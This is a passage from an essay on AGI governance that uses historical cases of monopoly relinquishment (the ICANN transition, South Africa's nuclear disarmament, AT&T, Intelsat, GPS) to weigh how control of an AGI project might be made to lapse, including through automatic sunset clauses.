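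The US government took far longer to keep its promise to give up control of internet names. In 1998 it handed the management of domain names to ICANN, a new non-profit organization in California. It planned to end its own role by 30 September 2000, according to InternetNews' *U.S. to Hand Domain System Reins Over to Private Body*. But the Commerce Department kept the right to approve every change to the root zone file, the master list of endings such as .com. In 2005 the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, announced in *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* that the department would keep this role.

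It reversed that decision in March 2014. Five months earlier, the technical bodies that coordinate the internet had called for a faster transfer, soon after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance damaged trust in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016), the agency ruled out any plan that would give its role to governments or an intergovernmental body. Critics in Congress still feared that hostile states would gain influence, and some tried to block funding for the transfer. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, 16 years later than first planned.

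The United States gave up little real power. It had never refused a change ICANN requested, and its role was mainly to reassure users that someone could step in if ICANN failed. It kept its seat on ICANN's committee of governments (NTIA, *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship*, 2016), and ICANN remained subject to California law.

### South Africa's bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them up, according to South African History Online's *The Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons* (2011). It had a monopoly on the bomb only within Africa, but no other holder among these cases gave up its most dangerous capability.

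South Africa began its nuclear weapons programme in secret in 1974. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the weapons destroyed in February 1990, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Parliament and the public learned about the bombs only in March 1993. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, De Klerk (1993) explained that Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola and the Cold War was over, so the bombs had become an obstacle to better foreign relations. The United States lifted its nuclear sanctions after South Africa joined the treaty.

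Babbage's *White Elephants* offers another explanation, that the white minority government wanted to "tie the hands" of a future government led by the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid. De Klerk denies this, but The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* doubts that his security officials agreed. The two explanations are compatible, and both depend on the bomb being useless against the government's main problem, which was domestic.

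An independent auditor, a nuclear physicist, had to account for every gram of nuclear material and confirm that the hardware and designs had been destroyed. International inspectors checked the result in 1993. South Africa kept its enrichment technology and recast the uranium for civilian use, and the nuclear security nonprofit NTI reports that the country still held about 84 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 2015. An AGI project would find it much harder to prove that it had disarmed, since a copy of the weights fits on a few storage drives and gives off no radiation.

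### Holders that refused

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States and Russia have since dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but all five countries still have nuclear weapons.

The promise has no deadline. The other members originally had some leverage because the treaty was due to run for 25 years and they could have refused to renew it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely without getting a date for disarmament.

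Events since then have given the five little reason to disarm. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for a promise from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia later invaded it. Ukraine never had full control of those weapons, so it is a poor example of a monopoly ending, but any government that considers giving up a decisive technology will remember the invasion.

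Companies also resist giving up control. In June 2000 a federal judge ordered Microsoft to split in two after finding that it had illegally protected its monopoly on operating systems. Microsoft appealed, a higher court threw out the order a year later, and the company stayed whole.

### What made holders let go

Legal force worked only on AT&T, which depended on courts to enforce its own contracts and patents. Even so, the government's defence officials sided with AT&T in both lawsuits. An AGI company that supplied the military could expect similar help.

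Rivals had opposite effects on commercial and military technology. The United States opened its reactor programme in response to foreign progress in nuclear power, and Intelsat's American majority ended after other countries had begun to catch up. But when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, the United States built many more nuclear weapons. AGI would have both commercial and military uses, so a project might respond to a rival's progress by selling more of its services while guarding its best models more closely.

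Commercial gain encouraged the US government to give civilians more accurate GPS and AT&T to give up its local telephone companies. Both could profit from doing so while keeping what they valued most. An AGI project could likewise sell weaker models to everyone and keep the strongest for itself, which would spread the economic benefits without sharing control.

New leaders ended South Africa's programme and reversed the 2005 decision on internet names, and new appointees began to open American aviation to competition. But a change of leaders can also protect a monopoly, as when the case against AT&T weakened after Eisenhower replaced Truman.

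Deadlines for giving up control have a poor record. The US government gave up oversight of the internet's naming system 16 years late, and Intelsat's new terms took effect three years after the target. The government did stop adding errors to civilian GPS signals six years early, but by then the military no longer needed them. Patents expire much more reliably because the holder does not have to do anything, and courts stop enforcing the patent when its term ends. An AGI agreement would be stronger if the project's authority similarly lapsed unless others renewed it. Bostrom suggests a technical version of this, in which data centres run only while enough countries keep sending signed messages.

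These cases cannot show how often monopolies end peacefully. They cover only five holders or technologies, four of them American, and are well known partly because someone gave up control.

In each of these cases, the holder of the technology also faced outside checks it could not overcome. AT&T could not defy a federal court, and the United States could not stop Britain from building reactors. South Africa's government could not use its bombs to end its isolation or to govern a country whose majority rejected it. An AGI project with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to overcome all such pressure, so these cases are a guide only to the period before a project gains that advantage.

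### Which causes would still work on an AGI project

A US government project would face the least legal pressure to give up control, since the state would have to act against itself and could plead secrecy. A change of president would be the main opportunity. Presidents leave office on a fixed date, and a successor could open the project to others, though he might prefer to keep control himself. Congress could also make the project's legal authority and funding expire every two years unless it voted to renew them. That would work only while the project needed the money and the president obeyed the law.

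When the government steers private companies, its control is easier to undo, as the withdrawal of the Fable 5 order showed. Commercial pressure, elections and lawsuits would continue to influence the government as long as the companies remained separate and willing to complain.

In an AGI consortium, no court could force the strongest member to keep its word, and an election in one country would change only that country's votes. If the consortium were modeled on Intelsat, its members would also profit from the monopoly and so have a reason to keep it. The monopoly could still end if rivals made enough progress or if the treaty set an end date that took effect automatically. A laboratory modeled on CERN would have no profits to protect, but its governments might still value exclusive access to its models.

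A single dominant company would be the most exposed to legal force, at least at first. Officials could use antitrust law to break it up, and investors might accept a split that left them with the most profitable parts, as AT&T's did. But a case could take too long. The two cases against AT&T each took at least seven years to settle. Even if a company's methods only tripled in efficiency each year, they would be about 2,200 times as efficient after seven years.

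Licensing would be the easiest form to undo, because several companies would already be able to build the technology. Rejected applicants could sue, and new officials could issue more licences, as happened with airlines. A law that ended any cap on licences after a few years unless Congress renewed it would put the burden on licensees to show that the cap was still needed for safety.
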